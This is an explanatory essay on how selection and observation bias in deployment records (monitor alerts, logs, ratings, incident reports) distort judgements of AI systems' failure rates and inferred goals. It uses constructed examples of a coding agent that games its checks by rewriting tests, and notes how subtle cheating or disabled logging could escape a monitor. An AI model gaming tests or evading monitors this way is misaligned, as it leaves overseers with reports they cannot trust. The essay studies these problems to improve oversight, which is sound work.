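# Selection and observation bias in the deployment records used to judge AI systems

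## Deployment records and the goals inferred from them

A deployment record is stored or published information about what an AI system did in real use, such as session logs, alerts from monitoring programs, user ratings and accident reports. Developers, regulators and researchers use these records to judge how reliable a system is, and sometimes to infer its goals. No record is complete, and if the cases it includes differ systematically from those it omits, conclusions drawn from it suffer from selection bias. A related error, observation bias, comes from how people detect and record outcomes, and includes the effect of systems behaving differently when they are watched. Survey researchers and criminologists have long struggled with both. In AI systems, the product itself often introduces selection bias, because a safeguard that stops a bad action may also keep that action out of the record.

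Suppose a company gives a coding agent (an AI model that writes and runs code on its own) 10,000 programming tasks. In 800 of them, the agent cannot fix the bug, so it cheats by rewriting the test that would have exposed it. A monitor (a second program that checks the agent's actions) catches and deletes 760 of these runs, and deletes no honest ones. The company's archive then holds 9,240 runs, of which 40 contain cheating, a rate of 0.43%. The agent's actual rate was 8%, more than eighteen times as high.

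Every entry in that archive is accurate, and a reader can fairly conclude from it that customers seldom receive doctored code. But the archive provides almost no evidence of whether the agent is inclined to cheat.

### What each kind of record leaves out

Usage logs look the most complete because they do not depend on anyone complaining, but a study may use only part of them. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) drew a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from OpenAI's logs. They excluded people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, people who gave their age as under 18, anyone not logged in, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI had banned or deactivated. They also excluded business, enterprise and education plans. These exclusions are sensible for a study of what ordinary adults ask a chatbot, but a study of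 misuse would need to include banned accounts, since those are where one would look first.

Logs also contain little information about what happens after a session ends. For this reason, Anthropic (2026) added a survey to the June edition of its Economic Index report on the use of its Claude models. Respondents thought AI could do a larger share of their work than the usage data had implied. The survey has selection bias too, because, as Anthropic notes, it disproportionately reached heavier users.

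Monitor alerts provide a narrower record. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff, and no real conversation reached the highest level. OpenAI points out that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is some evidence that the monitor works, but employees report only what they notice, and a failure that both they and the monitor miss appears in neither record. Some activity may also go unmonitored. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on misbehaving AI agents and how to contain them, OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two reported cases.

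User ratings come from the small share of users who choose to give them. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a production system whose ratings implied that 34% of its answers were good, when the corrected figure was 83%. The example comes from an earlier filing of their own, so it is not independent evidence. They assume that unhappy users rate more often than happy ones. By contrast, 86% of the ratings were thumbs-up among the roughly 60,000 rated ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues examined. But that sample included only cases where the user went on to send another message, so it misses anyone who clicked thumbs-down and left. Without knowing which users rate, one cannot tell whether 86% overstates or understates how often users were satisfied.

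Incident reports pass through more filters than other deployment records. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six, in order. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record of it must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, a database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition of an incident. If 70% of the remaining cases passed each filter (an illustrative figure), fewer than 12% would pass all six.

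The incidents that get recorded tend to be sudden, dramatic and reported in English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone could report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with what companies disclose to investors, notes that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. A firm with many entries may therefore have worse products, more users or more journalists watching it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) concludes that no single party can see all the signs of harm, and that detection requires monitoring by several parties.

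### Why people want a goal and not only a count

Even if the company closed every gap in its records and learned that its agent cheats in 8% of tasks, it would still know little about what the agent would do on a job that has no tests to rewrite, or with access to the payroll. A failure count describes only the situations in which someone counted failures. Attributing a goal to a system means claiming that its pursuit of that goal best explains its behaviour, and such a claim also predicts what it will do in other situations. If the goal of passing the tests explains the agent's behaviour better than the goal of producing working code, one should expect the agent to find other ways to pass, such as hard-coding the expected answers.

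Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, illustrate the usual definition of goal-directedness with a mouse in a maze. The mouse is goal-directed towards cheese to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising for cheese" predicts its turns well, so a mouse that heads for the cheese at every junction scores higher than one that wanders at random. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the practical motive for attributing goals and beliefs to an AI system, which is to predict what it will do in new situations, including ones where thorough safety testing is infeasible. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a safety motive. It argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems grow more capable, because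 a system with a bad objective may behave well as long as that serves the objective. The paper also describes current evidence of deliberate scheming by AI as limited and often anecdotal.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse running through a maze to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the same path fits all three. In their view, a goal-directedness score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. The better-fitting goal can still be useful for prediction. But if a claim about a system's goal rests entirely on fit, it depends heavily on which behaviour the analyst sees. In the coding case, the monitor has deleted most of the runs on which "pass the test" and "fix the bug" predict different actions.

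Even a complete record of an AI's past behaviour can be too little to predict what it will do when conditions change. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that knows exactly how each of two treatments affects its patients. Some patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two internal models of the disease that agree on everything observed so far would now lead the AI to choose opposite treatments, and its past behaviour doesn't show which model it has.

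### The model alone, or the model with its safeguards

"The agent" in the constructed case could mean the model alone or the model together with its monitor. Customers deal with the combination, and 0.43% is the right failure rate for the work it delivers, as long as the tasks and the monitor stay the same. Another firm that plans to run the same model with a weaker monitor, or none, needs the model's own failure rate of 8%. The archive is fair evidence about the combination but badly misleading about the model alone, so anyone judging "the system" has to say which they mean. Goal attribution usually concerns the model alone, because the purpose of naming a goal is to predict behaviour in new settings, where the old safeguards may be absent.

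Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, make a similar distinction for the software that courts, hospitals and welfare offices use to predict who will reoffend, fall ill or stay unemployed. They want evaluators to measure the effect of the whole process around the predictive model, not just the model's accuracy. In one large pilot, researchers randomised which caseworkers could see a tool's suggestions for placing jobseekers in programmes, and the caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions, which no accuracy test of the model would have revealed. Deployment records also make it easy to commit the opposite error of judging the model by the results of the whole process. If staff ignore the tool, those results are no evidence about whether its suggestions were good.

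### How a filter changes the rate

The effect of a filter on a failure rate follows from Bayes' theorem:

recorded rate = true rate × P(recorded given failure) / P(recorded)

The selection function is the chance that an outcome of a given kind enters the record. In the coding case, a cheating run has a 5% chance of surviving the monitor and entering the record, while an honest run always does. The true cheating rate is 0.08 and 92.4% of all runs survive, so the recorded cheating rate is 0.08 × 0.05 / 0.924, or about 0.0043.

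It is often easier to work with odds, because the overall chance of recording then drops out:

recorded odds of failure = true odds × P(recorded given failure) / P(recorded given success)

True odds of 800 to 9,200 become recorded odds of 40 to 9,200. The bias in the odds depends only on the ratio of the two recording chances. A log that keeps 1% of runs, good and bad alike, gives a noisier estimate but not a biased one, while a log that keeps 99% of runs can be badly wrong if the missing 1% are the failures. A larger record does not correct the bias, since a million tasks under the same monitor would give 0.43% again, with a narrower margin of error.

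The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate how much likelier dissatisfied users were to leave a rating. In Morandi and Viswanathan's production example, the corrected odds of a bad answer were 17 to 83, while the ratings showed 66 to 34. If each rating matched the quality of its answer, dissatisfied users must have been about nine and a half times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating.

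### Three ways for cases to go missing

How well an analyst can correct for missing cases depends on why they are missing. Cases missing by chance do the least harm. If a company stores only every hundredth run to save disk space, the stored runs should fail about as often as the rest. Statisticians call such data "missing completely at random".

Whether a run is recorded may instead depend on something the analyst can see, such as the type of task. In another constructed example, an agent handles 9,000 small fixes, of which it fails 2%, and 1,000 large migrations, of which it fails 20%. Its overall failure rate is 3.8%. The company stores every migration but only one small fix in ten, so the log shows 218 failures in 1,900 runs, or 11.5%. The analyst can recover the true rate by weighting the failure rate for each type of task by that type's true share of the work. This assumes that, within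 each type, failures and successes were equally likely to be logged. The standard name for this condition is "missing at random", although the gaps depend on the type of task. Morandi and Viswanathan state the same condition for ratings within each topic, and concede that it is strong.

The condition fails when recording depends on the outcome, which statisticians call "missing not at random". The deleting monitor is a nearly pure case. Sorting its archive by type of task does not recover the missing failures. The same 40 cheating runs and 9,200 honest ones would remain if the agent had cheated 80 times and the monitor had caught half, or if it had cheated 4,000 times and the monitor had caught 99%. The cheating rate is therefore not identifiable from the archive, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine it.

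Estimating the true rate requires information from outside the records, such as the monitor's estimated recall, the share of real failures that it flags. Even a count of the tasks started helps. If the company knows that it started 10,000 tasks, it knows that 760 runs are missing, and the true rate must lie between 0.4% (if all the missing runs were honest) and 8% (if all of them involved cheating). *Deviant Machines* proposes that reporting rules require a similar count, of the contained cases alongside the failures. Morandi and Viswanathan found the same problem with simulated ratings. Without outside information on how readily pleased and displeased users respond, every version of their model missed the true quality by 22 to 33 percentage points.

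### Correlations that the filter creates

A filter can also make unrelated things look connected. Suppose that, out of 1,000 runs, 100 have a tight deadline in the instructions and 100 have a faulty test. The two are independent, so 10 runs have both. Suppose too that runs go wrong only when they have at least one of these problems, that either one is enough, and that the company keeps only the runs that went wrong. Its file then holds 190 runs, with a faulty test in 10 of the 100 that had a tight deadline and in all 90 of those that didn't.

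Across all 1,000 runs, faulty tests turned up in 10% of cases with or without a deadline. But a run needed at least one of these two causes to get into that file, so any run in it that lacks one must have the other. A reader who saw only the file could easily conclude that the agent copes better with faulty tests under time pressure, and might build a theory of its motives on that. Statisticians call this collider bias. It can affect any file that holds only incidents, even one that lists every incident.

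### Stating the claim before choosing the data

Whether a filter matters depends on the claim being made. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should start with the decision and then ask what evidence would bear on it, but often start with the data at hand. In their example, companies that tested self-driving cars in California had to report disengagements, which are instances when the automation handed over control or a human took it back. These counts help track one company's tests but cannot be used to rank companies, because companies choose different vehicles, routes and conditions, and did not have to report tests in other states, on private roads or in simulation.

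Federal crash reports lack a denominator, the number of occasions on which a crash could have happened, so a company that drives more miles collects more reports. One study of Waymo's cars supplied one, 7.14 million miles driven without a human driver, and compared the crashes with benchmarks for human drivers. Lin and colleagues rate that as stronger evidence, though only for the kinds of road and conditions that the comparison matched. They also note that the operator has both the best data and a stake in the answer.

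The same problem can arise with coding agents. Suppose agent A cheats in 8% of 10,000 tasks and its monitor flags a quarter of those cases, producing 200 alerts. Agent B cheats in 4% of 10,000 tasks and its monitor flags 90% of those cases, producing 360 alerts. Engineers can use both sets of alerts to find failures, but ranking the agents by fewest alerts would put A first, even though it cheats twice as often as B.

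Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before they interpret any data. It would specify the capability in question, the opportunities for failure, the conditions of use, how events enter the data, and who controls access to the data. Their position paper has one case study and no new measurements, and it leaves the working protocol to others. It does warn that information nobody collects from the start may be impossible to recover later. For the coding agent, "customers rarely receive doctored code" and "this model rarely tries to cheat" are different claims, and testing the second requires the deleted runs, or at least a random sample of them. A company that kept only its archive and a task counter can test the first claim, but it can only narrow the rate of attempted cheating to between 0.4% and 8%.

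## How a filtered record changes which goal fits best

The archive in the cheating example greatly understated how often the agent cheats. An analyst who uses such an archive to decide which of two goals the agent has could make a worse error, because the wrong goal may fit the record better.

### From a goal to a prediction about the record

If an agent pursues goal g, a share p(y|g) of its runs should end in outcome y, which might be an honest pass, an honest failure or cheating. The analyst uses these shares to calculate each candidate goal's likelihood, which is the probability of the observed runs if the agent pursues that goal. The goal with the highest likelihood fits the data best.

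But the analyst observes only the runs that entered the record. Let s(y) be the selection function, the chance that a run with outcome y enters it. If the agent pursues g, the chance that a run ends in y and also enters the record is p(y|g)s(y). Adding this product over all outcomes gives the chance that a run enters the record at all:

Z(g) = sum over y of p(y|g)s(y)

A run picked at random from the record therefore has outcome y with probability

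p(y | recorded, g) = p(y|g)s(y) / Z(g)

This is the same calculation that gave the recorded cheating rate, except that the analyst now does it once for each goal. For N independent recorded runs, the logarithm of the likelihood is

log L(g) = sum of log p(y|g) over the runs + sum of log s(y) over the runs − N log Z(g)

The middle term is the same for every goal, so it cancels when one compares them. The filter still affects the comparison through Z(g), which depends on the goal. If the monitor deletes cheating, a goal that predicts a lot of cheating has a low Z(g), and subtracting N log Z(g) raises its score. Without that term, the score would penalize the goal for predicting runs that had little chance of appearing in the records.

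Astronomers who study colliding black holes routinely make this correction. *An introduction to Bayesian inference in gravitational-wave astronomy* (2018) explains that detectors pick up a collision more easily if it is close, if the black holes are heavy, or if their orbit faces the Earth. A catalogue of detections therefore contains too many heavy pairs. *Model exploration in gravitational-wave astronomy with the maximum population likelihood* (2022) divides the likelihood of each event by the detectable fraction of the population, which is Z(g) under another symbol. *Gravitational-wave inference in the catalog era* (2019) explains that this division is necessary because the analyst uses only data that contain a detection, and the probabilities of such data must add up to one.

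Astronomers can also measure their selection function. *Hierarchical Population Inference with Normalizing Flows for Binary Black Holes* (2026) does so with an "injection campaign", in which researchers add simulated signals and count how many the search finds. The nearest equivalent for a coding agent would be to plant known cheating runs and count how many the monitor misses.

The formula assumes that the goal behind a run affects its chance of entering the record only through the run's outcome. This can fail if the outcome categories are too coarse. An agent that aims to deceive its users might cheat more subtly than one that merely cuts corners, so the monitor would miss more of its cheating. Splitting "cheating" into crude and subtle kinds would help. Astronomers searching for black holes face a similar difficulty because detection depends on noisy data, not directly on the black holes'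 true masses. *DAGnabbit! Ensuring Consistency between Noise and Detection in Hierarchical Bayesian Inference* (2023) shows that a popular shortcut ignores this difference and generally gives biased results, although the bias may be small where the chance of detection changes slowly.

### A deletion that reverses the verdict

In a constructed example, a coding agent cannot honestly solve about a fifth of its tasks. If its goal is to do the task (goal A), it nearly always reports failure when it gets stuck, whereas if its goal is to get a pass mark (goal B), it cheats about half the time. The agent in fact has goal B. It does 10,000 runs, and a monitor deletes 95% of those that contain cheating.

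| Outcome | Goal A predicts | Goal B predicts | Runs that took place | Runs left in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | 80% | 80% | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Honest failure | 19.9% | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cheating | 0.1% | 10% | 1,000 | 50 |

If the analyst ignores the deletion, the honest passes make no difference, since they have a probability of 80% under both goals. Each honest failure favours A by ln(0.199/0.1), or 0.688 nats, which comes to 688 nats over 1,000 failures. A nat is the natural-logarithm unit of evidence, and each one multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Each recorded case of cheating favours B by ln(0.1/0.001), or 4.605 nats, which comes to 230 nats over 50 cases. The balance of 458 nats favours A, the wrong goal, and multiplies its odds by roughly 10 to the power of 199.

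Accounting for the deletion changes which goal fits best. The chance that a run survives is 0.8 + 0.199 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.99905 under goal A and 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905 under goal B. With N = 9,050, the term −N log Z(g) adds about 9 nats to A's score and 903 to B's, a net gain of 895 for B. Subtracting A's earlier lead of 458 nats leaves B ahead by 437.

Allowing for the deletion reverses which goal fits better. If one ignores it, B predicts 905 cases of cheating in a record of 9,050 runs, but there are only 50. A predicts about 1,800 honest failures, but there are only 1,000. Both predictions are badly off, but B fits worse. If one allows for the deletion, B predicts 8,000 passes, 1,000 failures and 50 cases of cheating, which matches the record exactly, while A still predicts about 1,800 failures.

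Both goals predicted that 80% of runs would be honest passes, but the share in the archive is 88.4%, about 20 standard deviations higher. This was a warning that neither goal fitted the data, and an analyst who only checked which goal fitted better would have missed it.

The correction correctly identifies B as the best fit, but it doesn't recover the evidence lost with the deleted runs. On the full set of 10,000 runs, B would have led by 3,917 nats, about nine times its corrected lead. A task counter can recover the difference. If the analyst knows that 10,000 runs took place, and that runs go missing only when the monitor deletes them for cheating, then each of the 950 missing runs is as strong evidence for B as a recorded case of cheating, and B's lead returns to 3,917 nats.

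Such figures are unreliable as real-world odds because they assume that the runs are independent, that A and B are the only candidates, and that the analyst knows both the predictions and the deletion rate. An analyst who thought the monitor deleted less than about half of the cheating would still choose A from the same record. Small errors in Z(g) also add up, because the formula uses it once for every recorded run. Overstating Z(B) by 1% would lower B's score by 90 nats. *When (not) to trust Monte Carlo approximations for hierarchical Bayesian inference* (2025) studies this problem in a toy example with 100 detections, comparing estimates of the selection term based on between 10,000 and a million simulated events.

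The predictions also mix up goals with skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that ability can confound judgements about goals, since a system may try to do something and still fail. In the example, A's figure of 19.9% depends on a guess about how many tasks are too hard for the agent. A more skilled agent with goal A might pass 88.9% of its tasks honestly, fail 11% and cheat in 0.1%. Those rates would fit the recorded passes and failures almost perfectly and reduce B's lead from 437 nats to 186. The remaining evidence for B would then come from the 50 cheating runs that the monitor missed.

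### Goals that no archive can separate

If the monitor had caught everything, even that evidence would be gone. In another constructed comparison of two goals, an agent that wants working code passes 80% of its tasks honestly, fails 20% and never cheats. A second agent wants a pass mark by the easiest route, so it rewrites the tests whenever it has permission to edit them, which is in 10% of tasks. It works honestly on the other 90% and passes 80% of those, so its outcomes are 72% honest passes, 18% honest failures and 10% cheating.

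If the monitor deletes every run that involves cheating, the easiest-route agent's archive contains passes and failures in a ratio of 72 to 18, or 80% to 20%. The two archives then have the same distribution, so every recorded run is equally probable under both goals. The analyst therefore cannot identify the goal from the archive, however large it grows, and can only rely on whatever made one goal more plausible to begin with.

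Two goals leave the same kind of record whenever they imply the same proportions among the outcomes that can pass the filter. Any difference between them must then be in which outcomes the filter removes or in how many it removes.

A little information from outside the archive can distinguish between goals that fit the record equally well. A task counter would show 10,000 runs started and about 9,000 recorded, which rules out the agent that wants working code, provided that runs can't disappear in any other way. A single cheating run that the monitor missed would also rule out that agent, whatever the monitor's recall.

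### How a filter's purpose is credited to the model

A filtered archive hides a bad goal and can also make the agent appear to have a good one. This follows from the mathematics of training.

Developers often adjust a language model by rewarding some outputs while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the best possible result of such training:

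new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof by rewriting the training objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the model's behaviour and the distribution in the formula. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the model's behaviour matches that distribution exactly.

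Neither paper discusses deployment records, but the formula for a filtered record has the same form, with s(y) in place of exp(r(y)/β). If a monitor deletes 95% of cheating from the record, the remaining outcomes have the same distribution as the unfiltered outcomes of an agent trained with a penalty of about 3β for cheating, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Deleting all cheating would be equivalent to an infinite penalty.

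If an analyst fits a reward function to the archive and leaves out the selection function, the result is the agent's own reward plus β log s(y). The analyst will then attribute to the agent a wish to avoid cheating that came from the people who built the monitor. In the two-goal example, the agent cheats in one run in ten, but the archive shows cheating in only one run in 181, so a reader might well call the agent scrupulous.

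A filtered record can also make a system appear to seek out harm when it causes harm only through rare mistakes. If a database is 100 times as likely to record a harmful run as a harmless one, fitting a reward to it adds a bonus of 4.6β for causing harm, because ln 100 is about 4.6. A company that shares only its successful runs will make its agent look unusually determined to succeed.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

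Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour, has been a research field for decades. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that scores each action in each situation, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and tries to find the reward function. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes two reasons Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave in 2000 for doing this. The results could be used to model how people and animals learn, or to build an agent that does well at the same task. Ng and Russell added that a reward function is often much more compact than a list of what the agent does in every situation.

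The difficulty is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A reward function that gives every action the same score makes all behaviour optimal, so it "explains" anything. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains when an agent chooses somewhat at random but prefers better actions. If the agent takes action a in situation x with probability π(a|x), every reward function of the following form would produce exactly that behaviour:

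reward(x, a) = λ log π(a|x) + v(x) − γ × (expected v in the next situation)

The constant λ is how random the agent's choices are, and the discount factor γ is how much weight it gives later rewards compared with immediate ones. The function v gives the value of each situation and can be any function. With 10 situations and 4 actions, the reward function has 40 unknown numbers. The agent's choice probabilities supply only 30 independent facts, since the four probabilities in each situation must add up to one. That leaves 10 numbers undetermined, one for each situation.

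An agent's behaviour does not reveal whether it likes something for its own sake or for what it leads to. A coding agent that runs the tests after every edit may have a reward for passing tests or for delivering working code, which passing tests makes more likely. The distinction matters once the agent's environment changes. Cao and colleagues prove that one can recover the reward function, up to a constant, by observing agents with the same reward but two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. People usually can't adjust the discount factor of a deployed AI system, so the practical option is to vary its environment, as experiments designed to separate goals do.

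This ambiguity exists even when the record is complete. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer repeatedly sees every action in every situation, and can therefore work out the agent's choice probabilities by counting. A monitor that deletes cheating breaks that assumption, so the counts are wrong before anyone infers a reward from them.

A related mistake is to misjudge which options the agent had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper packet will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The usual formula for inferring preferences divides the weight of the chosen option by the total weight of all the options, so including one that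 the shopper never considered makes the total too large. An analyst makes the same error by assuming that an agent was able to cheat but declined, when a safeguard had blocked the attempt or deleted the run.

Freedman and colleagues used simulated grid worlds to measure the harm from wrong assumptions about a person's options. A robot watched a simulated person's route and inferred how much they minded crossing lava. In one test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so crossed some lava. The robot assumed they had also considered a route that avoided the lava altogether, and it formed very wrong beliefs about what they valued. In tests with randomly chosen sets of options, however, the typical mistake did no harm because it was too small to change what the robot did. The average harm was greatest when the robot's assumed options only partly overlapped with the person's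 real ones and the real ones did not include the best option. In extreme cases, the robot concluded the opposite of the truth. By analogy, wrong assumptions about what a monitor blocks may often do little harm, but an analyst can't tell from the record alone whether a given case is harmful.

### Scoring how goal-directed a system is

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to identify the goal a system pursues. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how much a system's behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal at all. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

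To calculate MEG, one first picks a utility function, which scores outcomes by how well they serve the proposed goal. An agent might pursue that goal with more or less success, so for each possible level of success one finds the policy that reaches it while otherwise behaving as randomly as possible. This avoids adding assumptions about the agent that the goal does not require. One then takes whichever of these policies best predicts the agent's real behaviour, and compares it with guessing at random:

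MEG = average of [log(probability the policy gave to the action taken) − log(1 / number of possible actions)]

If the agent makes several decisions, one adds up this quantity over them.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that must turn left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse turns towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best available policy predicts that it will do so with 80% probability, and the average logarithm of its predictions is −0.50. The average for random guessing is −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. MEG ranges from zero for a mouse that turns at random to 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, for one that always turns towards the cheese.

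A filter can greatly raise the score. In an invented extension of the example, a camera operator throws away 95% of the clips in which the mouse turned the wrong way. The 80% mouse now seems to turn towards the cheese 98.8% of the time, and its score rises from 0.19 to 0.63. The mouse that turns at random seems to go the right way 95% of the time and scores 0.50, which is much higher than the 80% mouse's score on the complete film.

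MEG has other limits that matter for deployment records. MacDermott and colleagues say that one cannot compute it from observational data alone, because it depends on how well other policies would have done, so one must be able to run different policies in the environment. The score also depends on which outcomes the analyst measures, and an agent may score low because its real goal concerns something that nobody recorded. Conversely, any fully predictable system gets the maximum score if one treats its own actions as its goal, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would mean little.

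The difficulty of the goal also matters, because success is weak evidence that a system was aiming for a goal when many policies would achieve it. In a small grid world with a cliff, the researchers enlarged the target area and found that the best policy's score on that goal went down. For the same reason, passing an easy set of tests shows little about whether an agent wants to pass tests.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that is easier to compute. It compares how likely a policy is to arise from picking a random reward function and then a near-optimal policy for it with how likely it is to arise from picking a policy at random. They train a classifier to estimate this ratio. For language models they used a looser proxy, training the classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether its developers had fine-tuned it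 on feedback about one word fragment in each text or about all of them. The classifier also worked on models trained on a different set of maths problems. This approach does not rely on logs of behaviour, so a monitor that deletes logs would not distort it. But recognising that a model was tuned on sparse feedback is far from showing that it has a goal of its own.

### When information is missing from the runs

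A record may contain every run and still leave out something that the decision-maker knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors correctly prescribe treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else, but the dataset omits blood pressure. Standard inverse reinforcement learning might infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose badly a quarter of the time.

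Their method assumes that the experts chose well and estimates how much hidden information would be needed to make that true. It first fits the best single reward function to the recorded data. It then holds that function fixed and allows an adjustment for each patient or run, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments as small as possible. The average size of the adjustments indicates how much relevant information the record may be missing.

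The researchers tested this on simulated journeys in which the traveller knew which way to turn at a junction but the record did not show why. Standard inverse reinforcement learning predicted 67.9% of the choices around the junction, and the new method matched 99.6%. When the researchers hid two independent facts instead of one, the average adjustment grew from 1.2 to 2.7. In a cancer-treatment simulator, it grew from 0.54 to 1.65 as they hid more of the patient's condition. In real intensive-care records, the adjustment was 5.6 with all the recorded measurements and 13.7 with only the time of each decision. Adding measurements that had little to do with treatment barely changed it, which suggests that the method responds to relevant information rather than just the number of columns.

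The higher accuracy is weaker evidence than the sizes of the adjustments. The method fits a separate adjustment to each run after seeing what happened in it, which helps it score well, whereas the sizes increased with the amount the researchers had hidden.

The main difficulty in using this method to judge AI systems is that it assumes the decision-maker is competent and well-meaning. That is reasonable for doctors, but for an AI agent it is often what the evaluation is trying to establish. If a coding agent deletes a file for no visible reason, the method will search for hidden information that would justify the deletion, and an evaluator may wrongly clear an agent with a bad goal. The method also cannot detect missing runs. If a monitor has removed all cheating from an archive, only ordinary passes and failures remain, and nothing in them would need explaining.

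Some records have gaps in the middle of a run, as when a taxi loses its GPS signal. Analysts can ignore the gaps, or use expectation maximisation, which repeatedly guesses the missing steps and refits the reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that calculates the probability of getting from the last recorded point to the next one by any route, without guessing which route the taxi took. On real taxi journeys, this method beat both alternatives. Expectation maximisation sometimes did worse than ignoring the gaps if it sampled too few possible routes. However, the new method doesn't account for why the signal disappeared, so it would mislead if drivers switched off their GPS before taking a detour. A gap in an agent's log would be suspicious for the same reason if the agent could turn off logging.

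### Whether there is a goal to find

All these methods assume that it makes sense to look for a system's goal. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this for reasons that go beyond missing data. They point out that several goals fit the mouse's path to the cheese, and that the usual models treat an agent's decisions as independent of what other agents decide. If two mice are competing for the cheese, one might move away from it as a bluff or because it has a poor sense of smell. Telling which requires modeling what each mouse believes about the other, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

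Rajcic and Søgaard do not think that looking inside the system solves the problem. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that systems can implement the same goal in many different ways. This is fairly weak evidence, because the networks were tiny and, as they acknowledge, the result may be due to the type of classifier they used. Xu and Rivera's classifier, which used internal activity instead of raw weights, did find a consistent difference.

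*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a similar doubt about language models. Several combinations of beliefs and goals may predict the same behaviour, and there may be no fact about which of them a system has. We can at least guess an animal's goals, since most animals want to eat, mate and avoid danger, but we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of a language model. The paper suggests that models which take actions, such as coding agents, may be easier to study, because their actions can contradict what they say.

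A goal attribution can be useful without describing an inner fact, because it can serve as a prediction that might turn out to be wrong. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* shows one way to test such a prediction. The researchers told a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to walk through a grid to a goal square. They then rotated, reflected or transposed the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. If the model was heading for the goal square, these changes shouldn't affect its performance, and the researchers found no significant difference.

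The same experiments included grids with a key but no door. The key was useless, yet the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. The description "it wants to reach the goal square" had predicted the model's behaviour well in the rotated grids, but it didn't predict this. A better description would have to include some attraction to keys, or to objects that look like part of a task. Adding that doesn't require deciding whether the model has a goal in any deeper sense.

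Rajcic and Søgaard accept much of this. They are open to treating measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, as long as researchers are clear about the assumptions and use the measures only where they fit. They would prefer to study how agents behave in realistic simulations, without first specifying a goal. The two sides therefore disagree less than the paper's title suggests. The objection counts against anyone who claims to have discovered an agent's one true goal from its logs, but not against someone who claims that one goal predicts its behaviour better than another over a stated range of situations.

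Even that more modest claim has limits. Bellot and colleagues assume that an internal model of the world guides an agent's actions, and they derive bounds on how well anyone can predict the agent in a new environment from its past behaviour. A new environment is also a fair test only if the analyst can see the outcomes on which the goals differ. If the company moved its coding agent to new tasks but kept a monitor that deleted all cheating, the agent that wants working code and the agent that wants the easiest pass could still leave identical records.

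## Checking who uses the system and who gives feedback

Before a monitor can delete a run or any other safeguard can act, users have decided whether to adopt the system, which tasks to give it, and whether the company may keep the results. Afterwards, they may rate an answer, complain about it, or stop using the product. Each of these choices changes the failure rate that an assessor measures; some raise it and others lower it.

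### Who adopts the system

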